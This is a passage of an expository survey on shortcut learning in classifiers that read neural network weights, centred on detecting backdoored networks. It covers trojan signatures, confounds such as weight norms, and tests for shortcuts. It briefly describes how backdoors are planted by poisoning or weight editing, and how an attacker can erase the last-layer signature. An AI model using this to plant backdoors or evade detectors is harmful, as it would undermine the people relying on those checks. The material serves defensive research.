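# Shortcut learning in classifiers that read neural network weights

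## Classifiers that take a network's weights as input

A trained neural network consists of an architecture, which fixes how its units connect, and a long list of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted. Together they determine the network's output for every input. Since about 2020, researchers have trained a second network to take a trained network's weights as input and predict something about that network. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that the field describes similar ideas under many names. The second network alone is called a meta-model, a meta-classifier and a meta-network. A plainer name for it is weight classifier, and the network whose weights it reads can be called the base model.

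Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, started from a small image network and retrained its later layers to recognise one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. After 60,000 repetitions with randomly chosen categories, a weight classifier could name an unfamiliar base model's category from its weights alone about 71 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. The classifier may have encoded how the base model responds to pictures, or it may have relied on something much simpler, such as the weights of networks for one category being spread slightly wider than those for another. The accuracy figure is compatible with both explanations, and the difference matters when someone applies the classifier to networks from a different training process.

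### From trained networks to a prediction

The procedure varies little from paper to paper. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) define it formally in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. A learning procedure A takes a training set S and hyperparameters λ (settings such as the optimiser, the learning rate or the spread of the initial weights) and returns weights W = A(S, λ). They drew about 30,000 random choices of λ for each of four image datasets and trained one base model per choice. Every base model had the same small architecture, with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each and a fully connected layer on top, totalling 4,970 weights. They labelled base model k with T_k, its measured accuracy on test images. The pairs (W_k, T_k) make up the model collection, which other papers call a model zoo.

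A simple way to turn weights into an input is to flatten them into one vector. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) does this layer by layer, listing the numbers in each filter or matrix and then the layer's biases. Some weight classifiers are transformers, the architecture behind language models. Transformers take a sequence of tokens, so the weights must be cut into pieces. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a language model one token per row of each weight matrix, with a tag identifying the matrix.

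Training then adjusts the weight classifier until its predictions fit the labels. For a numerical label such as accuracy, Unterthiner and colleagues minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and measured values. For a yes-or-no label, the simplest method is logistic regression, which multiplies each weight of the base model by its own coefficient, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) select the most informative weights and then use logistic regression on them to look for tampered networks.

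The last step is a test on base models not used in training. Unterthiner and colleagues set aside half of each collection and used it only once, to score the predictor that had done best on the other half. They also trained only one network per choice of hyperparameters. Runs that differ only in their random seed produce very similar networks, so splitting them between the training and test sets makes the test too easy.

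People also try to predict properties other than accuracy from a network's weights. Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 networks with randomly chosen training recipes and found that a weight classifier could identify the dataset, optimiser, activation function and initialisation scheme fairly well, but not the batch size. Huster and colleagues try to detect backdoors, as does Langosco in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, which uses a collection of about 4,000 clean and backdoored image networks.

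### Why read the weights at all

Running a network on some labelled images measures its accuracy, and Unterthiner and colleagues concede that this would be a very strong baseline. They mainly wanted to understand what training does to weights, and saving computation was a minor benefit. The practical case for reading weights is stronger when the property appears only on rare inputs, and backdoors are the clearest example.

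A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network F that classifies ordinary images x correctly, but for which F(g(x)) = t for any x, where g is an operation such as stamping a small coloured polygon on the image. The attacker chooses both g and t. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding triggered examples with the wrong label to the training data, but they can also edit the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a US intelligence community research programme, describes an editing method that needs only 15 clean examples and their triggered counterparts.

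Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding a backdoor. The miniature transformers that Kabra and colleagues examined take four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, and in their standard attack the trigger is one particular token in first position. If a tester draws inputs uniformly at random, one in 1,000 contains the trigger on average, so the probability that 1,000 test inputs all miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If the trigger were three particular tokens in fixed positions, the chance per input would fall to one in a billion. Kabra and colleagues also cite work by Draguns and colleagues on backdoors made from cryptographic circuits, which no efficient procedure can activate without the key. Methods that study a network's internal activity have the same problem, because they too must run the network on some input. Atkinson thinks it would be foolish to abandon these methods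 and proposes weight reading as a complement to them, for behaviour that a chosen set of inputs would never bring out.

Weight analysis is fast and needs no inputs or knowledge of the trigger, which suits a buyer who has received a network from a third party without its training data. However, Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion, a compute-intensive search for the input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in their programme, especially as the networks grew, while weight analysis did best on small ones.

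Researchers usually score backdoor detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. For example, if two backdoored networks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the detector correctly ranks three of the four pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, so its AUC is 0.75. The TrojAI programme first used cross-entropy, which penalizes confident errors severely. It switched to AUC after competing teams spent much of their effort adjusting the probabilities reported by detectors that already separated the networks reasonably well.

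A classifier with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Kabra and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 for their standard attack, but at the threshold where the classifier caught 94 percent of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20 percent of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one.

### Two explanations for the same accuracy

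A base model with weights w computes an input-output function f_w, and the weight classifier reads w and outputs c(w). The classifier may score well on the test set because it has formed a behavioural representation, an internal encoding that depends on f_w. In the pure case, c(w) depends only on f_w, so two sets of weights that compute the same function always receive the same output, however much the weights differ.

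The rival explanation is that c(w) depends on weight-distribution statistics. These summarize the values in a weight tensor (the block of numbers belonging to one layer) and ignore their positions. Examples are the mean, the variance, quantiles such as the median, and the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Unterthiner and colleagues use seven statistics: the mean, the variance and five percentiles from the minimum to the maximum. They compute these separately for the weights and the biases of each of four layers, which replaces the network's 4,970 weights and biases with 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers. Those 56 numbers predict accuracy very well. Shuffling the weights within a layer leaves all seven statistics unchanged but generally ruins the network.

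Some properties of the weights fall between these extremes. For example, the singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Randomly shuffling the matrix's entries changes its singular values, so they depend on more than the distribution of the entries, but they don't determine which inputs the network assigns to which class. A weight classifier may well combine several kinds of evidence, and its accuracy alone doesn't show how much it relies on each.

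Weight statistics may give a classifier a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training distribution but relies on something other than the intended property. Kabra and colleagues found a shortcut while training their language model to calculate what a block of a small transformer would output. The model received the block's weights and the vector h that enters the block, and its accuracy stopped improving at 45 percent. Blocks of this kind add their result to h and pass on the sum, so h alone partly predicts the output. A classifier given only h scored 45.1 percent. The language model had been answering from h and had never learned to process the weight matrices. The low accuracy aroused suspicion, but a shortcut that reached 95 percent might have been mistaken for success.

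### Symptoms and confounds

Whether a weight statistic is a bad basis for prediction depends on why it correlates with the label. The statistic is a symptom if the property of interest causes it, and a confound if it correlates with the label only because of how the model collection was built.

Fields and colleagues found a symptom of backdoors in the last layer of image networks, and they can explain where it comes from. That layer has one row of weights per class, and the score for class i is the product of row W_i with a vector z of features from the layers below. A training step on one example changes the row by

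ΔW_i = η (y_i − ŷ_i) z

where η is the step size, y_i is 1 if the example carries label i and 0 if not, and ŷ_i is the probability that the network currently gives to class i. The bracket is positive only for examples with label i. An ordinary row therefore gains multiples of the features of its own class and loses multiples of the features of all others. The attacker, however, has put the label t on triggered images from every class, so row W_t gains features from all of them. In most image networks z has passed through a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero, and so these gains push the average of the row upwards.

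The detector that follows from this averages each row, then divides the gap between the largest and second-largest averages by the gap between the largest and smallest. Fields and colleagues tested it on 502 clean and 174 backdoored TrojAI networks. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2 percent of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8 percent of the clean ones. A weight classifier that learned this rule would be useful even though the rule doesn't measure how a network responds to images.

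Looking for symptoms also has limits. The rule of Fields and colleagues failed on an age-recognition network whose target row was unusually low before the attack, because the attack didn't raise it enough to stand out. They also showed that an attacker could remove the signature by penalizing the row's average during training, though this lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points and left an odd new pattern in the target row. Some kinds of network don't show the symptom at all. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) reports no major shift in the last layer of backdoored models that detect defects in code, even when all the other layers were frozen. This may be partly because the argument for the signature assumes features that are never negative, and language models generally don't end in a ReLU, which would guarantee this.

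Suppose someone builds a collection by training clean networks for ten rounds, then makes each poisoned network by training a clean one for ten more rounds on triggered images. If the weights grow a little with every round, the poisoned networks will have larger norms, and a weight classifier can separate the two groups by norm alone. A classifier that does this will also reach an AUC close to 1 on held-out networks from the same builder. But the weights grew because of the extra training, not the backdoor, so the classifier will flag a clean network trained for twenty rounds and pass a poisoned one trained for only ten.

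Such accidents are easy to produce because the labels come from the training recipe. Ground truth about what a network has learned is hard to obtain, as Atkinson points out, so researchers try to enforce a property through training and label the network accordingly. Any other difference between the two recipes then also correlates with the label. The results of Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that a weight classifier could easily detect such differences, because choices such as the optimiser leave traces even in 5,000 consecutive weights from a much longer list.

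The effect of a trigger on the weights can be hard to separate from the effect of class size. Poisoning often adds images to the target class, and a class with more images might get a larger row of weights even without a trigger. Fields and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs, using one class with 210 training images and another with 2,250. The target row stood out whichever of the two classes they attacked, and the clean networks had no outlier despite the imbalance. This is evidence against class size as the explanation, but the triggered images still add to whichever class is the target. A stricter control would add the same number of ordinary images to one class in a clean network's training set.

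Huster and colleagues found that the norms of a network's weights carry some information about whether it was poisoned, but they say that they have no strong justification for why. In a TrojAI round of image networks, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.64 on held-out networks from the separate norms of all the weight tensors. The average norms of clean and poisoned networks overlapped so heavily that they were no better than chance for telling the two apart, although one might expect a poisoned network to have larger norms because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. The information in the separate norms could be a symptom of the poisoning or a by-product of how the programme trained its networks, and nobody has resolved which.

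### The order of hidden units

Different lists of weights can make a neural network compute the same function, which complicates any attempt to read the weights. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the flattened list of weights but not the network's output for any input, because the next layer adds the same products in a different order. Such a reordering is called a function-preserving permutation.

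The units in a layer of n units can be arranged in n! equivalent orders, because any of the n can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on. For 16 units, that is about 2.1 × 10^13 orders. The small base models of Unterthiner and colleagues have three layers of 16 convolutional filters, each of which counts as a unit, so about 9 × 10^39 orderings of the weights compute each function. Training from random initial weights is equally likely to end at any of them.

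This arbitrary order is a serious problem for a weight classifier because the number in a given position of the flattened vector plays a different part in each base model. Eilertsen and colleagues warn that two networks from the same recipe may lie further apart in weight space than two from different recipes. Huster and colleagues found that their linear detector sometimes did little better than guessing on base models trained from random weights. Sorting the numbers in each tensor by size, which removes the arbitrary order, gave much better results. On networks that shared a pretrained starting point, and presumably much of its ordering, sorting made the detector slightly worse. Huster and colleagues note that a sorted tensor amounts to a very fine set of quantiles, so sorting turned the detector's input into weight-distribution statistics.

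If a classifier's output stays the same when a layer's units are reordered, that is weak evidence that it represents the network's behaviour. A classifier that computes only the mean and variance of each layer's weights gives the same output for all 2.1 × 10^13 orderings of a 16-unit layer, and so does one that encodes the function the network computes.

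## Why classifiers learn shortcuts, and the best documented cases

If a rule based on behaviour and a rule based on weight norms both label every network in a model collection correctly, the training data provide no reason to prefer either. Which rule the classifier learns depends on its inductive bias, which is everything in its architecture, initialization and training procedure that makes it learn some rules more readily than others. Researchers have studied this bias mainly in image and text classifiers, where a person can look at an input and guess what the classifier has picked up.

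### Rules that fit the data equally well

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, at the top left or bottom right. A classifier can therefore separate the classes by shape, number of white pixels or location. A person would use shape, but a network with three fully connected layers learned to use location. This worked for new pictures with the same layout, but when the objects appeared in other places, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

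An overfitted decision rule works only on the training data, so it fails on a test set from the same distribution. A shortcut passes that test but fails when the distribution changes, while the intended solution works in both situations. Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one dataset at random, which leaves the same shortcuts in both parts, so the standard test can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts.

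A network's architecture affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this would have kept it from using location to tell stars from moons. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared architectures by adding a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels, whose position depended on the class, to images from four standard datasets. All the networks scored almost perfectly on test images with the patch and much worse on images without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy and vision transformers the most. But the patch indicated the class by its position, which convolutional networks are poorly suited to using, so the ranking may not hold for other shortcuts, such as texture. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard image networks classify a picture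 of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. These predictors may behave very differently on other data, and the procedure has no way to select the right one. Changing only the random seed can change which one it returns.

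They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the shortcut is the best predictor on the training distribution. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor's judgement may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so a network that ignores the ink will score worse on the training distribution. But the ink is useless if the network is supposed to make the diagnosis before a doctor does.

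Both failures can occur in backdoor detection. In the invented collection whose poisoned networks had extra training, the norms alone separate poisoned networks from clean ones. If traces of the backdoor itself also separate them perfectly, the problem is underspecified, and some training runs may produce a classifier that uses those traces. If the traces identify only 90 percent of the networks correctly, the norm is the more accurate predictor on this collection, and the failure is structural. In that case, searching more thoroughly for the best score will favour the shortcut.

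### Predictive features and available features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a classifier can extract it from the input. To vary the two separately, they generated inputs from two hidden quantities, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature indicated the correct class 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before adding the two features together.

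When the core feature and the shortcut were each right 90 percent of the time, deep networks preferred the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. For example, when the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time and amplified 64 times as strongly as the core feature, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This bias grew with the number of layers.

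Hermann and colleagues found a similar result with images of a circle, whose colour was the shortcut feature, and a square, whose colour was the core feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle when the circle covered more pixels, even if its colour predicted the class less reliably. In photographs of birds, the networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at recognising birds against misleading backgrounds.

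Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for how the two properties trade off in wide two-layer networks with ReLU units. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 80 percent of the time has μ = 0.84. The network is therefore more sensitive to the weaker feature when that feature's amplification is more than 1.28/0.84, or about 1.5, times that of the stronger one. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the rule is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

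### A worked example with two features

A short calculation shows how scale alone can decide which feature a classifier uses. Take a label y that is either 1 or −1 and inputs x = (y, 5y). Both features reveal the label perfectly, but the second is five times larger. Logistic regression computes the logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose sign gives the predicted class and whose size gives the confidence. A training step on one example changes the weights by

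Δw = η σ(−m) y x

where η is the step size, m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) is the margin by which the classifier gets the example right, and σ(−m) is the probability it currently gives to the wrong class. Since y² = 1, the product y x is (1, 5) for examples of both classes. If training starts from w = (0, 0), every step adds a multiple of (1, 5), and the weights always stay in the ratio 1 to 5.

With weights (c, 5c), the logit is cy + 25cy = 26cy, and the second feature supplies about 96 percent of it. On a test input (y, −5y), where the features disagree, the logit is cy − 25cy = −24cy, so the classifier follows the second feature and is almost as confident as before. If the first feature was the intended one, the answer is wrong, and the training data could not have revealed the problem because the two features always agreed there.

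This seems to conflict with another result of Hermann and colleagues, who found linear models, including logistic regression, to be relatively unbiased towards available features. The results differ because the classes in their experiments overlapped, which gave the loss a single lowest point. Making a feature five times larger then makes its best weight five times smaller and leaves its contribution to the logit unchanged. The loss in the worked example has no lowest point, because any weights with w₁ + 5w₂ > 0 classify every example correctly and making them larger always reduces the loss further. The ratio between the weights therefore depends on the path that training takes. Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, but their theorem concerns whether rescaling a feature changes the direction of the learned function, not the feature's share of the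 logit.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that logistic regression can rely more on a shortcut than on the intended feature, even when the shortcut is less reliable. Their inputs contained one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90 percent of the time but was ten times larger, and 298 noise features. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right. On test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 percent, although the perfect feature alone would have given 100 percent.

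When some set of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, logistic regression moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A large feature can produce that margin with a small weight. In the worked example, the first feature alone would need a weight of 1 and the second only 0.2. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the classifier used the shortcut for the 90 percent of examples where it worked and fitted the other 10 percent through accidental patterns in the noise. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so this can happen without an excess of parameters. Weight classifiers have many more inputs in which to find such patterns, since even very small base models have thousands of weights.

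Puli and colleagues propose a loss function that encourages equal margins on all examples. In their experiment, the shortcut raises the margin on some examples and lowers it on others, so equalizing the margins forces the classifier to use the perfect feature. This works only if the shortcut fails on some training examples. When every input has the form (y, 5y), the shortcut never fails, and any weights give equal margins.

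### Simple features first

Simplicity, like scale, can make a feature more available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a colour photograph. One class combined zeros with cars and the other combined ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks ignored the photographs completely. Shuffling the photographs among the test images left the networks' AUC (here, the area under the precision-recall curve) at 1.0, while shuffling the digits reduced it to 0.5, the level of guessing when the classes are equally common.

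In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when it allowed at most 95 percent accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100 percent. Neither combining the predictions of several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later rigorously defined this simplicity bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

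Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image networks first use averages and covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Later in training, the networks also use higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by adjusting each pixel so that its distribution over one class of images matched its distribution over another, while changing the images as little as possible. In one example, they gave a photograph of a Pekinese dog the pixel distributions of goldfish photographs. The grass became slightly darker and the fur slightly redder, but a person would still see a dog. Between roughly 16 and 4,000 training steps, networks assigned such images to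 the class that had supplied the pixel distributions, most strongly at about 500 steps. As training continued, higher-order statistics became more important. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found the same order of learning in diffusion models, which generate images.

Longer training may not remove shortcuts, even if networks eventually learn the more complex statistics. Every change to the weights contains the factor σ(−m), which approaches zero as the margin m grows. Once a shortcut has made the margins large, further training hardly adjusts the features that networks learn more slowly. In ordinary image datasets, averages and covariances leave many errors, so networks continue to learn other features. Suhail and Sethi gave their networks a shortcut that worked for every training image, and longer training made the networks rely on it even more.

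It is still uncertain why networks learn some patterns before others. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn the most common patterns first, and that simple statistics happen to describe those patterns in natural data. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, provide some support for the idea that the data matter as much as the learner. They generated images from coarse and fine patterns and found that networks first learned whichever class was most distinctive, even when it contained only the finest patterns. The easiest statistic for a weight classifier to learn may likewise differ between model collections.

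### Why behaviour is a difficult feature to read from weights

A classifier can compute the squared norm of a weight matrix by squaring each entry and adding up the results. But a network's output depends on products of weights from different layers, so to compute it the classifier has to match the right weights with each other.

A network with one input, two hidden units, one output and no activation function computes (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x, where u = (u₁, u₂) are the incoming weights and v = (v₁, v₂) are the outgoing weights. If u = (1, −1), the output is 2x when v = (1, −1) and −2x when v = (−1, 1). These two networks have outputs of opposite sign, but their layers contain the same numbers, so no classifier that uses only weight-distribution statistics can tell them apart.

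The order of learning that Refinetti and colleagues found suggests that labels that depend on products of weights are harder to learn when the networks being read are deeper. Suppose each weight on a path through such a network is 1 or −1 at random, and the label is the sign of their product. With two weights on the path, each weight has the same average in both classes, but the average of their product differs. With three weights, the products of pairs also have the same average in both classes, and only the product of all three distinguishes them. Each further layer adds another factor. If weight classifiers learn simple statistics first, as image networks do, they will learn such a label late. If the norms already predict the label, the classifier's margins may become large before it makes any progress on the products.

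This argument extends results about images and text to network weights. Real networks have more regular weights than this example assumes, which may make some of their behaviour easier to read from the weights. The argument gives a reason to expect shortcuts in weight classifiers, but experiments on weights are needed to measure how strong they are.

### Clever Hans and the painted maze

The classic case of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his investigation in 1907, varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans answered correctly only when both were true, because he was responding to small, involuntary movements that people made when he reached the correct number of taps.

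Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the different paints on its walls. The rats had seemed to be distinguishing subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, this apparent ability disappeared. The story is based on a personal communication from the early 1990s, so it is closer to an anecdote than to a documented experiment. In both cases, the researchers learned how the animals performed so well only by removing one source of information while leaving the task unchanged.

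### Hospitals and scanners

Zech and colleagues (2018) studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but often did worse on X-rays from elsewhere. As Geirhos and colleagues explain, a network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that appeared on its X-rays. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so a network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

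A made-up example shows how much such a shortcut can raise a classifier's AUC. Suppose that two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and that pneumonia appears in 300 from the first hospital and 20 from the second. A classifier gives every X-ray from the first hospital a high score and every X-ray from the second a low one. About 94 percent of the pneumonia cases come from the first hospital, compared with 42 percent of the other X-rays. If ties count as half, the classifier's AUC is 0.76, although it has learned nothing about lungs. At a third hospital it would give every patient the same score, and its AUC would be 0.5.

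DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in COVID-19 detection systems that seemed accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) mentions other medical shortcuts: the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgical marks on skin, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and chest drains, which appear only in patients who have already been treated. Some cues are invisible to people, since networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) treats hospital markers, image resolution and demographic differences as current problems.

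However, a network may contain information about the hospital or scanner without using it for its diagnosis. Wong, Pegios and colleagues investigated this with fetal ultrasound images in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2026). They trained a network to recognise whether an image showed the head, abdomen, femur or thorax, which it did with 95.8 percent accuracy. They then froze all its layers except the last and trained a new last layer to identify the scanner from the same features. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.914, which shows that the features contained information about the scanner.

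Wong and colleagues tested whether the original classifier used this information by comparing the last layer for body parts with the last layer for scanners. Each layer has one row of weights per class, which points in the direction that raises the score for that class. They restricted the rows to directions in which the features vary, then calculated the cosine of the angle between a row for a body part and a row for a scanner. A cosine near zero means that the two decisions depend on unrelated directions. The cosines were consistently low, and they remained low when a network was trained on both tasks at once, even though its AUC for the scanner rose to 0.997.

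*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* tests its method on a known shortcut by comparing two smaller datasets. In the balanced dataset, each of three scanners supplied 300 images of each body part. In the biased one, most images of each body part came from a single scanner. One scanner supplied 700 of the head images, for example, and the other two supplied 150 each. The rows for body parts and scanners became more closely aligned after training on the biased data, especially in networks trained on both tasks. They stayed unrelated after training on the balanced data.

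Wong and colleagues conclude that low alignment rules out a shortcut as the cause of poor performance on a new scanner. This seems too strong, because the method compares only the last layers, and an earlier layer could already have mixed scanner information into a feature that appears to represent a body part. High alignment can also be misleading. In a network that predicts premature birth, the row for birth weight was strongly aligned with the prediction, but the features contained so little information about birth weight (an AUC of 0.61) that the researchers dismissed the result as meaningless. Testing the network trained on the biased dataset with balanced images would show more directly whether the scanner affects its predictions.

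A more direct approach is to scan the same material with several scanners. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes ScanGen, a method that uses tissue specimens scanned this way and trains the network to represent each specimen's scans alike. The tissue is identical in each scan, so any difference between the predictions must come from the scanning. For predictions about EGFR, a gene involved in cancer, ScanGen reduced the variability between scanners from 0.389 to 0.121 and raised the AUC from 0.738 to 0.768.

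According to the same review, the scanner or hospital may correlate with real differences in disease severity or in how doctors refer patients, so a network that ignores this cue may also lose useful information. Removing the norm from a weight classifier's input carries a similar risk, because the backdoor itself could cause part of the difference in norm.

### Language tests that models passed without understanding the question

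In natural language inference, a classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and usually has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer depends on both sentences, but in 2018 Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues independently trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, and these did much better than always choosing the most common answer. This was possible because the people who wrote the hypotheses worded them differently depending on which answer they were asked to produce. For example, when asked to write a contradiction, they often used a negative such as "nobody" or "never".

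These experiments showed that the datasets contained a shortcut, but a model that reads both sentences might still ignore it. A year later, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to find out which rules such models had learned. One suspected rule was to answer that the hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. This usually works in ordinary data, but it fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which have the same words and different meanings.

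In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) then used HANS to examine how much the result depended on chance. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, 100 times on the same inference dataset, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent, where zero means that the model accepted every false inference. Ordinary test scores therefore gave almost no indication of which models had learned to use word order. This remains one of the clearest demonstrations of underspecification, although BERT is now very old and the figures are weak evidence about current language models.

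Later work found that the difference is visible in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues tested whether they could move through weight space from one trained model to another without a large rise in the loss. They could do this within the group of models that used syntax and within the group that relied on shared words, but not between the groups. A weight classifier could therefore in principle detect which rule a network uses, although it might do so by recognising the network's region of weight space, without representing either rule.

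Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two further statements connects them. BERT performed almost as well as untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in correct statements than in incorrect ones, so the model could score well by choosing statements that contained them. Niven and Kao added a copy of each problem with the claim negated and the correct answer reversed. Each of these words then appeared equally often in correct and incorrect statements, and accuracy fell to chance. The new problems required no more reasoning than the old ones, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

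### Tests for shortcuts

These cases rely on four kinds of test. The easiest to run is a partial-input baseline, which withholds the information that the task supposedly requires. Examples include a classifier that sees only the hypothesis and a weight classifier that sees only the mean and variance of each layer. A high score proves that a shortcut exists in the data, but not that a classifier with the full input uses it. The evidence that it does is stronger if the full classifier does no better than the baseline, as happened with the language model of Kabra and colleagues. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the baseline may have omitted the relevant cue.

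Balancing the data removes the association between a suspected shortcut and the label. Niven and Kao balanced cue words, and Wong and colleagues balanced scanners. When collecting balanced data is too expensive, researchers can score subgroups separately, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation. In the invented pneumonia example, the AUC of 0.76 would fall to 0.5 within each hospital, because the classifier gives every patient at a hospital the same score. The equivalent for a backdoor detector is to compare clean and poisoned networks trained for the same number of rounds. Both methods work only for shortcuts that someone has thought of and recorded.

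A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an input and leaves the rest alone. Shah and colleagues did this by exchanging the digits or the photographs. Belrose and colleagues suggest two checks for whether a network uses only simple statistics. If it does, giving an image the simple statistics of another class should change the prediction, while destroying all information except the image's own simple statistics should leave the prediction the same. For weights, the second check might mean shuffling the entries of a matrix. The edited input may look unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier can fail on it for that reason alone. Belrose and colleagues reduce this risk in the first check by changing each image as little as possible.

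The last test uses data from a new distribution, such as X-rays from another hospital or networks from another training procedure. This comes closest to practical use, but the results can be hard to interpret because several things change at once. Wong and colleagues point out that a new scanner may produce poorer images or show the same anatomy differently, and accuracy will then fall even if the classifier uses no shortcut. The test can also miss a shortcut that is present in the new data. Wang and colleagues found that image networks could recognise some classes from only 5 percent of the frequencies in a picture, and that a new test set containing the same frequencies made generalisation look better than it was. Two collections of backdoored networks may also share a shortcut if their builders used similar code.

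McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs suggest that any of these tests would be more useful if the classifier were trained several times with different random seeds. If all the runs fail on the new data in the same way, the training data probably favour the shortcut and need to change. If only some fail, the classifier can learn a better rule from the data, but the ordinary test score can't show which runs learned it.

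## How much simple weight statistics predict

A statistics-only baseline is a partial-input baseline for weight classifiers. It predicts the label from summaries of the weight values, without their positions. A high score shows that these statistics are enough to predict the label in that model collection, but it does not show that a classifier given all the weights uses the statistics.

Most published comparisons concern accuracy. The main study is still by Unterthiner and colleagues, whose collection contains about 120,000 small convolutional networks.

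### The networks and the 56 numbers

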